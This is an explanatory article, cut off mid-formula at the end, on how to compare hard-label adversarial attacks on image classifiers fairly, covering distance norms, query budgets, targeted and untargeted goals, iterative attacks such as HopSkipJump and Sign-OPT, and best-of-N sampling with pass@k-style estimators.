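# Fair baselines for comparing adversarial attacks: targeted and untargeted goals, iterative search and best-of-N sampling

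## What a hard-label attack is and what a comparison measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer for it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat "dog" after changes that a person would hardly notice. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding adversarial examples. Developers and researchers run attacks to find out how easily a model fails. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks that work on image classifiers without access to the model's internals.

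Anyone who proposes a new adversarial attack has to show that it improves on existing ones, usually by running it alongside a few older attacks, called baselines. A better result may mean that the new method is better, or that the attacks had different goals or ran with different resources. Hard-label attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's top label, illustrate this problem well because papers on them differ in the goal, the starting point, the measure of distance and the number of inputs the attacker may submit.

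### Measuring the change

To a classifier an image is a list of d numbers, usually between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. For ImageNet, a test set with 1,000 classes, researchers often use 224 by 224 pixels, which makes d = 150,528. Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. The change is x′ − x, and a norm is a rule that turns this list of differences into a single length, the distance. Two norms are in common use:

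- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can give very different distances for the same change. Suppose an attacker changes only one value of a CIFAR-10 image, by 0.5. The distance is 0.5 under both norms. If the attacker instead changes all 3,072 values by 0.01, the ℓ2 distance rises only slightly, to about 0.55, but the ℓ∞ distance falls fiftyfold, to 0.01.

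Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, show how to convert these distances to the 0 to 255 colour scale. Multiplying an ℓ∞ distance by 255 gives the largest change to any value. Dividing an ℓ2 distance by √d and then multiplying by 255 gives a typical change per value. Their attack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.559 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 submitted inputs, a typical change of less than three steps out of 255.

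Papers often set a threshold ε, the largest distance at which an altered image still counts as a success. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in using an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for ImageNet. These are about 8 and 51 steps on the 0–255 colour scale, so much larger changes count as a success on ImageNet.

### What the attacker has to work with

With full (white-box) access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute a gradient, which measures how much the model's error would rise or fall as each input value changes. A company testing its own classifier has this access. One well-known attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step that moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the error.

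A score-based attacker can't see the model's weights but can submit images and read the model's confidence in each label. If the model returns "cat 0.62, dog 0.31" for a cat picture, and a small change to the picture lowers "cat" to 0.58, the attacker knows the change helped.

In the hard-label setting, also called decision-based, the model returns only the label "cat" for both pictures. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition service that answers only "match" or "no match". *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds medical imaging systems and commercial interfaces that withhold confidence scores on purpose, for privacy or to save resources on mobile devices.

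A query is one input submitted to the attacked model, together with the answer it returns. The query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may use on one image. Budgets also matter outside the laboratory, because queries can cost money, a stream of near-identical images can look like fraud, and providers cap the request rate. Google's vision service, for example, allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper.

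The word has a different sense in white-box work. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) count each forward pass through the model and each backward pass, which computes a gradient. A hard-label attacker cannot make backward passes, so a budget of 1,000 is not equivalent across the two literatures.

The attacker may also have a surrogate model, a separate model that does a similar job to the target and whose internals the attacker can inspect. The attacker can use its gradients to choose which changes to try on the target. In *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, the strongest hard-label attack, CISA, used a surrogate. So two attacks can both be hard-label, because the target returns only a label in each, even though one attacker has much more information than the other.

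### The hard-label problem in symbols

Let f(x) be the model's top label for x, and y the correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only with one wrong label t, which the attacker or the experimenter picks beforehand. A success indicator Φ expresses both goals:

- Untargeted: Φ(x′) = 1 if f(x′) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.
- Targeted: Φ(x′) = 1 if f(x′) = t, and 0 otherwise.

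The attacker's problem, in the form that Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give it, is then

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all images x′, subject to Φ(x′) = 1.

The attacker looks for the image nearest to the original picture that the model labels as the attacker wants. Since t is a wrong label, every image that satisfies the targeted indicator also satisfies the untargeted one, so the smallest targeted distance for a picture is at least as large as the smallest untargeted distance.

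What makes the problem awkward is that Φ is a step function. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to the image leaves the label as it was, so comparing two nearby images gives no hint of which way to go. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way round this by searching over directions instead of images. Pick a direction θ, walk away from x in a straight line, and record how far it is to the first success:

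g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which Φ(x + λ·θ/‖θ‖) = 1.

If the line never reaches a success, Xu and colleagues set g(θ) to infinity. The attacker now minimises g(θ) over θ. This helps because g usually varies smoothly. A small change in direction usually changes the distance to the boundary (the surface where the indicator switches) only slightly, so the attacker can tell a somewhat better direction from a somewhat worse one.

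Labels alone are enough to measure g. Cheng and colleagues step outwards along the line until the label changes, so the boundary lies between the last two points. They then repeatedly halve the gap between these points, keeping the half in which the label changes. Each halving takes one query, so shrinking a gap of length 1 to less than 0.001 takes ten queries, on top of those used to step outwards. Measuring g precisely even once therefore takes a fair number of queries, and hard-label attacks differ largely in how they avoid doing it too often.

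Whether g is an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance depends on how a paper scales its directions. If θ is scaled to ℓ2 length 1, g is an ℓ2 distance. Yuan and colleagues, following an earlier attack called RayS, allow only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1 and do not rescale them, so their g is an ℓ∞ distance.

### Two forms of result

A score-based attack starts at the original image and tries to cross the boundary without going further than ε from it. Zheng and colleagues explain that hard-label attacks mostly start with an image that already satisfies the indicator and move it towards the original. For a targeted attack, this starting image can be any picture of the target class, such as a photograph of a dog when the aim is to have a cat labelled "dog".

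Nearly every attack would then have a success rate of 100%, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting the mean or median distance for attacks that have no built-in limit on distance. It also allows an artificial threshold instead, if an evaluation states the threshold and counts anything beyond it as a failure.

Both options start from the same raw data. Run an attack on n images, and let dᵢ(Q) be the smallest distance at which it has found a success for image i within Q queries. A paper can then report

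- the distance reached after Q queries, meaning the median (or mean) of d₁(Q), …, dₙ(Q); or
- the attack success rate (ASR) within Q queries at threshold ε, meaning the share of images with dᵢ(Q) ≤ ε.

Chen and colleagues report both. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports median distances for ℓ2 but model accuracy for ℓ∞. Accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy multiplied by the attack's failure rate, so a model with 95% accuracy on clean images keeps 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% against an attack with a 60% success rate. The experimenters set the ℓ∞ threshold separately for each model and attack scenario, at the point where the best attack left an accuracy of roughly 50%, so this threshold was not a neutral constant either.

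The two forms can put the same attacks in opposite order. Take two invented attacks that have each spent 1,000 queries on the same five images, with these distances:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Image 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Image 3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Image 4 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Image 5 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Median distance | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| ASR at ε = 1 | 20% | 40% |
| ASR at ε = 2 | 100% | 40% |

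A has a much smaller median distance than B, but at ε = 1, B succeeds twice as often. At ε = 2, A is ahead again. The same two attacks rank differently across these rows because B does very well on two easy images and poorly on the others, whereas A is moderately good on all five.

A graph of success rate against ε shows why. Each attack's curve rises with ε, and its median distance is the ε at which the curve reaches one half. If A's curve lay above B's everywhere, the success rate at any threshold would rank the attacks in the same order as the median, apart from ties. Here the curves cross, so the two measures can give opposite orders, but only when ε is below both medians or above both. A threshold far above or below the typical distance is therefore a reason to look at the whole curve.

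Reversals also appear in published results, though they are not always large. Xu and colleagues compared their attack PARS-OPT with the older Prior-OPT on the image-and-text model CLIP, giving each the same two surrogates. At 4,000 queries PARS-OPT had the lower mean distance, 12.25 against 12.66, but also the lower success rate, 65.1% against 65.6%. That gap in success rate is five of the 1,000 test images, so the result is closer to a tie than to a contradiction. As one would expect, the reversal falls between 2,000 queries, where Prior-OPT led on both measures, and 6,000, where PARS-OPT did.

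The budget can matter far more than that. Chen and colleagues ran two baselines, Boundary Attack and Opt (the method of Cheng and colleagues), on 100 ImageNet images with an untargeted goal. After 5,000 queries, the median ℓ2 distance was 13.91 for Opt and 31.95 for Boundary Attack. After 20,000, it was 5.26 for Opt and 2.71 for Boundary Attack. Because the ranking reversed, reporting only one budget would mislead readers about the other. The paper's own attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, had the lowest distance at both budgets, so the paper's main claim does not depend on which one is reported.

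According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), one reason results from different papers cannot be compared is that some report success rates at a fixed threshold and others report median distances. The choice of threshold, ε, also affects rankings of models. Scionis and colleagues varied ε in a public ranking of defended classifiers that uses a single fixed value, and 17 defences moved by at least five places on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2.

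### What a gap in the numbers is evidence of

Fixing the form of result, ε and Q would hide these reversals, but it would not make two attacks comparable. In the targeted CIFAR-10 experiment of Yuan and colleagues, RayS had a higher success rate than another baseline, Bounce, at 1,000 queries (14.1% against 10.8%) but a much lower one at 5,000 (38.9% against 69.5%). Both attacks had the same norm, threshold, budget and goal. But Bounce started from an image of the target class, while RayS, which was devised for untargeted attacks, started from the original picture. The gap at 5,000 queries reflects both the search method and the starting point, and a reader cannot separate their effects from those two rows alone. Yuan and colleagues evidently saw the problem, since they also tested a version of RayS that is given the target-class image.

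A difference in software can also be mistaken for a difference between attack methods. Cinà and colleagues scored white-box attacks by how close each came to the best result from any tested attack, over a range of perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, the same attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one programming library and 26% in another.

A comparison of two attacks must hold some differences equal before a gap in their results is evidence about the methods. Access to the model, the use of a surrogate, the norm, the threshold and the budget are easier to equalize, because an experimenter can usually set them to the same value for every attack. The attack's goal and the way it uses its queries are harder. A method built to reach any wrong label may have no natural targeted version. An iterative attack uses each answer to choose the next query, while a best-of-N attack draws N candidates without learning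 from earlier answers and keeps the best one, so defining an equal budget for the two takes some work.

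## How an iterative attack spends its queries

Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and RayS are four well-known iterative attacks, and each gets something different from the same thousand queries.

### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Boundary Attack, the first hard-label attack that worked on large image classifiers. For an untargeted goal, the attacker draws images of pure noise until the model gives one a wrong label. This starting image is very far from the original. The attack then repeats three steps:

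1. Take a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and query the result.
2. If that image succeeds, take a small step towards the original and query again.
3. If the second image also succeeds, continue from there. Otherwise go back and draw another random step.

Each advance therefore takes at least two queries, and a failed step brings the attacker no closer. Failures still help to set the step sizes. Close up, a smooth boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the sideways steps should land on the successful side. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the sideways step. The attacker shortens the step towards the original in the same way, and the attack has converged when that step's length approaches zero.

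On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues also plotted distance against queries, and the change to the image became almost invisible long before Boundary Attack converged.

### Estimating a direction

Chen and colleagues point out that Boundary Attack is inefficient partly because it discards its failed steps. A failure also carries information, since it shows on which side of the boundary the image lies. Their attack, HopSkipJump, uses successes and failures alike. Each round has three parts:

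- **Binary search.** The attacker searches the line between the current successful image and the original for a point just on the successful side of the boundary.
- **Direction estimate.** From that point, the attacker queries images a tiny distance away in random directions, then adds up the directions that succeeded and subtracts those that failed. The result points roughly away from the boundary, into the successful region.
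- **Step.** The attacker moves in the estimated direction, halving the step until the new image succeeds. This leaves room for the next binary search to end closer to the original.

The attack uses most of its queries for the direction estimates. The first round uses 100 random directions and round t uses 100√t, so that later estimates are less noisy. A binary search takes 18 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 26 on a 224×224 ImageNet image, at the precision Chen and colleagues set for ℓ2.

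By these figures, a budget of 1,000 queries covers five rounds of HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. Those rounds take about 840 queries to estimate directions, 90 for binary searches and at least five to test steps. A sixth estimate would take another 245 and exceed the budget. The distance reported for HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries therefore comes from only five estimated directions.

Sign-OPT also estimates a direction, but it works with g(θ), the distance to the boundary along direction θ. Its predecessor, Opt, measures g along two neighbouring directions and compares the results, and each measurement takes tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) showed that one query is enough to determine which distance is shorter.

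Suppose the boundary is at distance 3 along the current direction. The attacker changes the direction slightly and submits the image at distance 3 along the new one. If this image succeeds, the boundary is at most 3 away, so the change helped. If it fails, the boundary is farther than 3 away. The attacker learns the sign of the change in g but not its size.

Sign-OPT tests 200 random changes in this way, adds up those that helped, subtracts those that did not, and moves θ accordingly. It then uses more queries to choose the length of the move and to find the new value of g by binary search. Cheng and colleagues chose 200 after trying several values on a small set of images. Smaller values gave noisier estimates and slower convergence, and larger ones required too many queries per estimate.

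Sign-OPT first needs a starting direction. For an untargeted attack, it evaluates g along 100 random directions and keeps the one with the shortest distance. For a targeted attack, it uses 100 images of the target class instead of random directions. This is a best-of-N step with N = 100 inside an otherwise iterative attack. At a small budget, a good part of Sign-OPT's result may come from this selection rather than from iterative refinement.

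The number of queries needed for the selection depends on how the attacker carries it out. A full binary search takes tens of queries per direction, so searching along all 100 directions takes well over 1,000. The attacker can use fewer by testing each new direction at the best distance so far and searching only if that test succeeds. The k-th random direction is the best so far with probability 1/k, so the expected number of full searches is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about five. If a search takes 20 queries, the selection takes about 200 queries, 100 for the tests and about 100 for the searches.

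### How good a direction 200 queries give

The alignment γ of an estimate is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient of g. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a sign-based estimate from q random directions at right angles to one another, Xu and colleagues give the expected squared alignment as

E[γ²] = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1),

where d is the number of values in the image. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, had earlier derived the same formula for a version of Sign-OPT with such directions.

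The formula follows in a few lines. Scale the true gradient to length 1 and let a₁, …, a_q be its components along the q directions. The estimate includes every direction with the correct sign, so γ = (|a₁| + … + |a_q|)/√q. Squaring the sum gives two kinds of term:

- q squares aᵢ², each with expected value 1/d, because the d squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1; and
- q(q − 1) products |aᵢ||aⱼ|, each with expected value 2/(πd).

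Adding these and dividing by q gives the formula.

For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. With q = 200, the expected squared alignment is about 0.042, so the typical alignment (its square root) is about 0.20. This corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, which is close to a right angle. The attack still makes progress because this alignment is much higher than the 0.018 typical of a random direction.

Alignment grows roughly with the square root of q, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. Alignment also falls as the image gets larger. For an ImageNet picture with d = 150,528, the same 200 queries give a typical alignment of 0.03, and a single estimate would need about 9,800 queries to reach 0.20.

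Some attacks need fewer of these queries because they draw their random directions from a smaller space, such as one of coarse patterns. Xu and colleagues tested their attack ARS-OPT with and without this restriction on images with 268,203 values. In an untargeted attack on the classifier Inception-v4, the mean distance after 2,000 queries was 46.60 with directions from the full space and 25.02 with directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions.

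Most of Sign-OPT's inaccuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from testing only 200 directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Even exact measurements along q directions in d dimensions would give an expected squared alignment of q/d, which here means a typical alignment of about 0.26. Using only signs, which Ma and colleagues say gives up a great deal of accuracy, lowers the alignment by about a fifth and saves a binary search for every direction.

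The formula assumes that every sign is correct, which depends on knowing where the boundary is. If the attacker believes the boundary is at distance 3 but it is actually at 2.9, many changes that increase the distance to the boundary will still produce a success at distance 3. The attacker therefore needs the binary search before each estimate. HopSkipJump has the same problem, since a binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. It reduces the error by adjusting the size of its test steps and by subtracting the average answer from each answer.

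### Flipping blocks of signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does without direction estimates. It searches only the directions made up of +1s and −1s. It starts with all plus signs and flips them in blocks, first the whole image, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It starts with large blocks because neighbouring values often need to move the same way.

After each flip, RayS tests the new direction by submitting the image at the best distance found so far. If the attack fails there, the new direction is no better, and RayS drops it after this one query. If it succeeds, RayS keeps the flipped block and runs a binary search to find the new, shorter distance, which brings the total for that candidate to perhaps ten queries.

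Even if every candidate were bad, RayS would use up a budget of 1,000 queries while still working through 512 blocks. Each block contains six values on CIFAR-10 and 294 on ImageNet, so RayS would have tested fairly coarse patterns but would not have begun to adjust single values.

Chen and Gu's RayS algorithm runs a binary search only for candidates that pass the one-query check. A later paper by Liu and colleagues says it runs one for every candidate, and a reader who relied on that description would greatly overestimate the number of queries RayS uses.

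An attack can also save queries when comparing good candidates. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBA* that measuring precise distances uses queries unnecessarily early on, when every direction is still far from the threshold. ADBA flips two blocks separately and tests both new directions at the same distance. If both succeed, it tries a shorter distance, and if both then fail, a longer one, until only one succeeds. It keeps that direction without measuring the exact distance for either. In one version of the attack, a comparison takes four queries on average. Because ADBA finds only an upper limit on its current distance, a table of distances may make it look slightly worse than it is.

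### Which queries count

An experimenter who counts only the queries in the main loop of an attack will miss several kinds:

- **Finding the start.** Boundary Attack may have to draw several noise images before one succeeds, and Sign-OPT compares 100 directions. Chen and colleagues began their untargeted attacks by mixing more and more noise into the original until the label changed, which takes a query at each noise level.
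- **Binary searches and step lengths.** These don't produce a new direction, but HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT need them in every round.
- **Final checks.** HopSkipJump ends with one more binary search. An attacker who then rounds the image to whole colour values also needs a query to confirm that it still succeeds, since rounding can push it back across the boundary.

The start matters most when the budget is small. Liu and colleagues are particularly interested in budgets below 100 queries, which Sign-OPT would use up just testing its 100 starting directions. Their attack computes its first direction from the original image's frequency pattern, without querying the model. A comparison that counted queries only after each attack had its starting direction would hide this advantage.

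Giving every attack the same starting image, as Chen and colleagues did for targeted attacks, removes one source of unfairness. It doesn't account for the queries needed to find that image, which matters when another attack in the comparison starts from the original image.

Attacks that submit queries in batches can also exceed a query budget. If a program checks the count only at the end of a round, HopSkipJump could begin its sixth estimate on CIFAR-10 just before reaching 1,000 queries and finish more than 150 queries over the limit. The simplest safeguard is to count queries inside the function that calls the model and refuse any beyond the limit.

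Even a complete count can mislead if a paper averages it over successful attacks only. Chen and Gu stopped each attack as soon as it came within the threshold, or after 10,000 queries, and averaged the queries over the successes. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump averaged 749.6 queries and succeeded on 19.9% of the images, while RayS averaged 574.0 and succeeded on 99.8%. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the averages to about 8,160 for HopSkipJump and 590 for RayS.

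An attack can lower its average number of queries by failing on the difficult images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Opt averaged fewer queries than Sign-OPT (3,260.9 against 3,784.3), but its success rate was only 20.9%, against 62.8% for Sign-OPT. Chen and Gu warn that Opt's average covers only the images that were easiest to attack.

### Distance as a curve

An attacker can stop any of these four attacks early and keep the best image found so far, so a single run gives a distance for every query budget up to the run's total. The curve of distance against number of queries can only fall or stay level, and its shape depends on how the attack uses its queries.

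Xu and colleagues report several points on each curve in their main results table. They attacked two classifiers, Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer, with 1,000 ImageNet images, and compared their methods with 13 baselines, including HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance after every 2,000 queries up to 10,000, and for targeted attacks also after 15,000 and 20,000. It also marks which attacks search a smaller space and which surrogate models they use. For targeted attacks, every method started from the same image of a given target class.

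Two of the baselines change places as the budget grows, as Boundary Attack and Opt did on ImageNet. GeoDA is an attack that treats the boundary near a point as flat and uses this to estimate its orientation. With an untargeted goal, it and Sign-OPT reached these mean distances:

| Queries | GeoDA, Inception-v4 | Sign-OPT, Inception-v4 | GeoDA, Swin | Sign-OPT, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.12 | 48.23 | 36.92 | 53.40 |
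| 4,000 | 14.33 | 23.27 | 28.03 | 26.41 |
| 6,000 | 12.49 | 14.97 | 24.54 | 16.93 |
| 8,000 | 11.01 | 11.07 | 21.59 | 12.41 |
| 10,000 | 9.69 | 8.79 | 19.12 | 9.90 |

On Inception-v4, GeoDA's distance is less than half of Sign-OPT's at 2,000 queries. The two are almost equal at 8,000, and Sign-OPT has the smaller distance at 10,000. On Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT overtakes GeoDA between 2,000 and 4,000 queries, so the ranking at 6,000 queries depends on the model.

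Sign-OPT's slow start is to be expected, because it uses 200 queries for each estimate and more for its starting direction and binary searches. It can therefore make fewer than ten moves in its first 2,000 queries. Cheng and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern when they compared Sign-OPT with HopSkipJump, which was slightly faster at first. Sign-OPT then caught up and in some cases ended with a smaller distance.

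Curves can also cross more than once. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted ℓ2 experiment on MNIST, Boundary Attack had a smaller median distance than Opt after 1,000 queries (6.14 versus 6.79), a larger one after 5,000 (5.45 versus 3.76), and a smaller one again after 20,000 (1.50 versus 2.07). Someone who saw only the results for the smallest and largest budgets would conclude that Boundary Attack was ahead throughout.

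Results at a single query budget also don't show whether an attack is still improving. Cheng and colleagues compared Sign-OPT with Guessing Smart, a version of Boundary Attack that chooses its random steps more carefully, which they ran without its surrogate component. On ImageNet, Guessing Smart was ahead after 4,000 queries, with an average distance of 16.69 against 23.19. After 160,000 queries, its average distance had only fallen to 12.88, while Sign-OPT's had fallen to 1.21.

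## What taking the best of N candidates reports

A best-of-N attack uses its queries in a much simpler way than the iterative attacks. The attacker

1. draws N altered copies of the original image from a fixed random distribution,
2. submits each copy to the model and notes which ones succeed, and
3. keeps the successful copy that is nearest to the original.

No answer affects a later candidate, so the attacker could submit all N copies at once.

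### What sets the distance

More queries usually bring the image closer to the original in an iterative attack, but in a plain best-of-N attack they mainly raise the chance that at least one candidate succeeds, because the sampling distribution largely determines how far the candidates are from the original.

Suppose the attacker adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image. Each candidate then lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77 from the original, and this distance varies by only about 0.035 from draw to draw. Even the nearest of 1,000 candidates is typically 2.66 away. If the attack succeeds, the reported distance will be about 2.7, whether the model's nearest boundary is at 0.3 or at 2.5. That distance mostly reflects the noise level the experimenter chose. The success rate at that noise level is the informative result,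 and it changes with N.

To get a distance that depends on the model, the attacker can run a binary search along the line from each successful candidate back to the original. Each search takes about ten queries for a precision of 1 in 1,000. If every candidate succeeds and gets a full search, 1,000 queries cover only about 90 candidates.

The attacker saves many queries by first checking each new direction with one query at the smallest distance found so far, as Chen and Gu do in RayS, and running a full search only if that query succeeds. The number of full searches then grows very slowly with the number of directions, as it does when Sign-OPT selects its starting direction, and 1,000 queries cover more than 900 directions. The smallest distance is the same as with a full search in every direction, as long as each line crosses the boundary only once. The attack still counts as best-of-N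 here, because the answers affect where the attacker tests a direction but not which directions the attacker draws.

### Selection that costs queries and selection that is free

Checking a label costs a query. Measuring a distance does not, since the attacker has both images and can compare them without the model.

An attacker whose candidates lie at different distances can submit them in order, nearest first. The first success is also the closest, so the attacker can stop there. If one candidate in ten succeeds regardless of its distance, this takes about ten queries on average, however large N is. The attacker could also generate a million candidates and submit only the nearest hundred. "Best of a million" would then describe an attack that used at most 100 queries, so a paper needs to state both the number of candidates and the number of queries.

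An attacker with a surrogate model can also rank the candidates by the surrogate's confidence scores, without querying the target, and then submit the most promising ones. This saves queries, but other attacks in the comparison may not have access to a surrogate.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the probability that a single candidate succeeds on a given image. If the draws are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

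probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each candidate independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for N = 100 and 95% for N = 300. When p is small, it takes about 0.69/p draws to have an even chance of at least one success.

The same argument gives the distribution of the smallest distance. Let F(r) be the probability that a single candidate succeeds and lies within distance r of the original. The best of N candidates then lies within r with probability

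1 − (1 − F(r))^N.

Setting this to one half gives the median result, which is the distance at which F(r) is about 0.69/N. For N = 1,000, only about 0.07% of single candidates would do as well, so the result depends on the extreme lower end of the sampling distribution.

How fast the best distance falls with N depends on the shape of the lower end of the distance distribution. Suppose the distances to the boundary along random directions follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The median best distance is then 8.5 for 10 directions, 7.5 for 100, 6.8 for 1,000 and 6.2 for 10,000. Adding a binary search does produce a curve of distance against queries, but in this example raising N from 10 to 10,000 lowers the distance by only about a quarter.

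### Estimating the result from stored draws

An experimenter need not run a separate attack for every N. Suppose that M stored draws on one image include k successes. For any N up to M, the estimated probability that N draws contain at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of N stored draws that contain only failures.

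This formula comes from research on programs written by language models, where a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts passes the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced it as an unbiased estimate, meaning it is correct on average over repeated experiments. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this by noting that any N of the M draws, picked at random, are a fair best-of-N experiment, and that averaging over all such groups gives the formula.

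Substituting the observed success rate, k/M, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N underestimates the best-of-N success rate on average. With one success in ten draws and N = 5, this gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The counting formula gives 50%, because half of the possible groups of five draws include the one success.

The estimate requires at least N stored draws, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* also proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer. This is because the average of any estimate based on M draws is a polynomial in p of degree at most M, while 1 − (1 − p)^N has degree N.

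The formula also works for distances. If k counts only the successes within distance r, the formula estimates the probability that the best of N candidates lies within r. One set of stored draws, with a measured distance for each success, is therefore enough to estimate the success rate at every threshold and for every N up to M.

### Images of unequal difficulty

All of these formulas apply to one image at a time. Suppose that a candidate succeeds with probability 0.04 on half of the test images and never succeeds on the rest. The average success rate of a single draw is 0.02. For N = 100,

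- the average rate predicts 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%, but
- the true success rate is ½ × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) = 49%.

Further draws cannot raise the true rate above 50%, whereas the prediction from the average approaches 100%.

Pooling the images always overestimates the best-of-N success rate, because 1 − (1 − p)^N rises steeply and then flattens. A high p on easy images therefore raises the average less than a low p on difficult images lowers it. The experimenter should instead apply the counting formula to each image and then average the results.

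Unequal difficulty also makes it hard to infer the strength of a single draw from a best-of-N result. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to create new pictures of a particular object, such as one dog, that a classifier would assign to a chosen wrong class. For each combination of object and target class, they drew ten pictures and kept the one for which the attacked model ranked the target class highest. This is a white-box attack, and the selection uses the model's scores, but taking the best of ten has the same effect.

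The attack succeeded in 97.82% of 780 cases. An older attack, DiffAttack, succeeded in 84.23%, and the paper describes no similar selection for it. If the ten draws are independent and all cases are equally difficult, a success rate of 97.82% corresponds to 32% for a single draw. If a few cases are impossible and the rest succeed every time, the single-draw rate is also 97.82%. The true single-draw rate could be anywhere between the two, so the published figure does not show which attack would succeed more often with one draw each.

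The comparison with another baseline, ProbAttack, is more informative because Zhang and colleagues gave it ten draws as well. It succeeded in 59.23% of cases. They reasonably regard being able to draw repeatedly as an advantage of this family of attacks, but readers still need to know how much of the result comes from it.

Experimenters sometimes have too few draws for the counting formula. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, deal with this by estimating how difficulty varies across a whole test set. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, or a mixture of several such distributions. With a single Beta distribution, the share of cases in which N draws all fail is

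(β/(α + β)) × ((β + 1)/(α + β + 1)) × … × ((β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)).

For large N, the share of failures shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than the exponential decline for a single p. With α = 0.5 and β = 24.5, the average p is again 0.02, and the success rate is about 56% after 100 draws and 85% after 1,000. Halving the remaining failures takes about four times as many draws.

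Tironi and colleagues tested the method on language models answering mathematics and science questions. With ten trials per question, they estimated the average success rate for every N from 1 to 60. The typical error was 2.86 percentage points, compared with 5.13 when they put the observed rates into the simple formula. They still recommend the counting formula whenever there are enough draws. The difficulty of attacking images may also be distributed differently from the difficulty of exam questions.

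### Why random directions are poor candidates

Best-of-N sampling is weak on images mainly because they have so many dimensions. Suppose the boundary near the original image is flat and lies at distance D, and let u be the unit vector pointing straight at it. Along a direction with alignment γ to u, the boundary is D/γ away. To reach the boundary within a distance of 10D, an attacker therefore needs a direction with an alignment of at least 0.1.

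Now draw a direction at random by setting each of its d entries to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its alignment with u is

X = (u₁s₁ + … + u_d s_d)/√d,

where the s values are the random signs. X averages zero, and its standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. The probability of a much better alignment is at most

P(X ≥ ζ) ≤ exp(−dζ²/2).

This bound follows from Markov's inequality, which implies that for any t > 0, P(X ≥ ζ) is at most e^(−tζ) times the average of e^(tX). That average is the product of the terms cosh(tuᵢ/√d), and each term is at most exp(t²uᵢ²/(2d)). Because the squares uᵢ² add to 1, the product is at most exp(t²/(2d)). Setting t = dζ gives the bound.

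For CIFAR-10 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is exp(−15.36), or about one in 4.7 million. The probability that N draws include such a direction is at most N times this, so an even chance requires over two million draws. The true number is larger. It is about 47 million if u is spread over many values, because X is then close to normally distributed.

Liu and colleagues approach the question from the other side and state how many draws are enough. According to their Theorem 1, at least one direction reaches alignment ζ with probability 1 − δ or more if the number of draws is at least

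ln(1/δ) × exp(Cdζ²),

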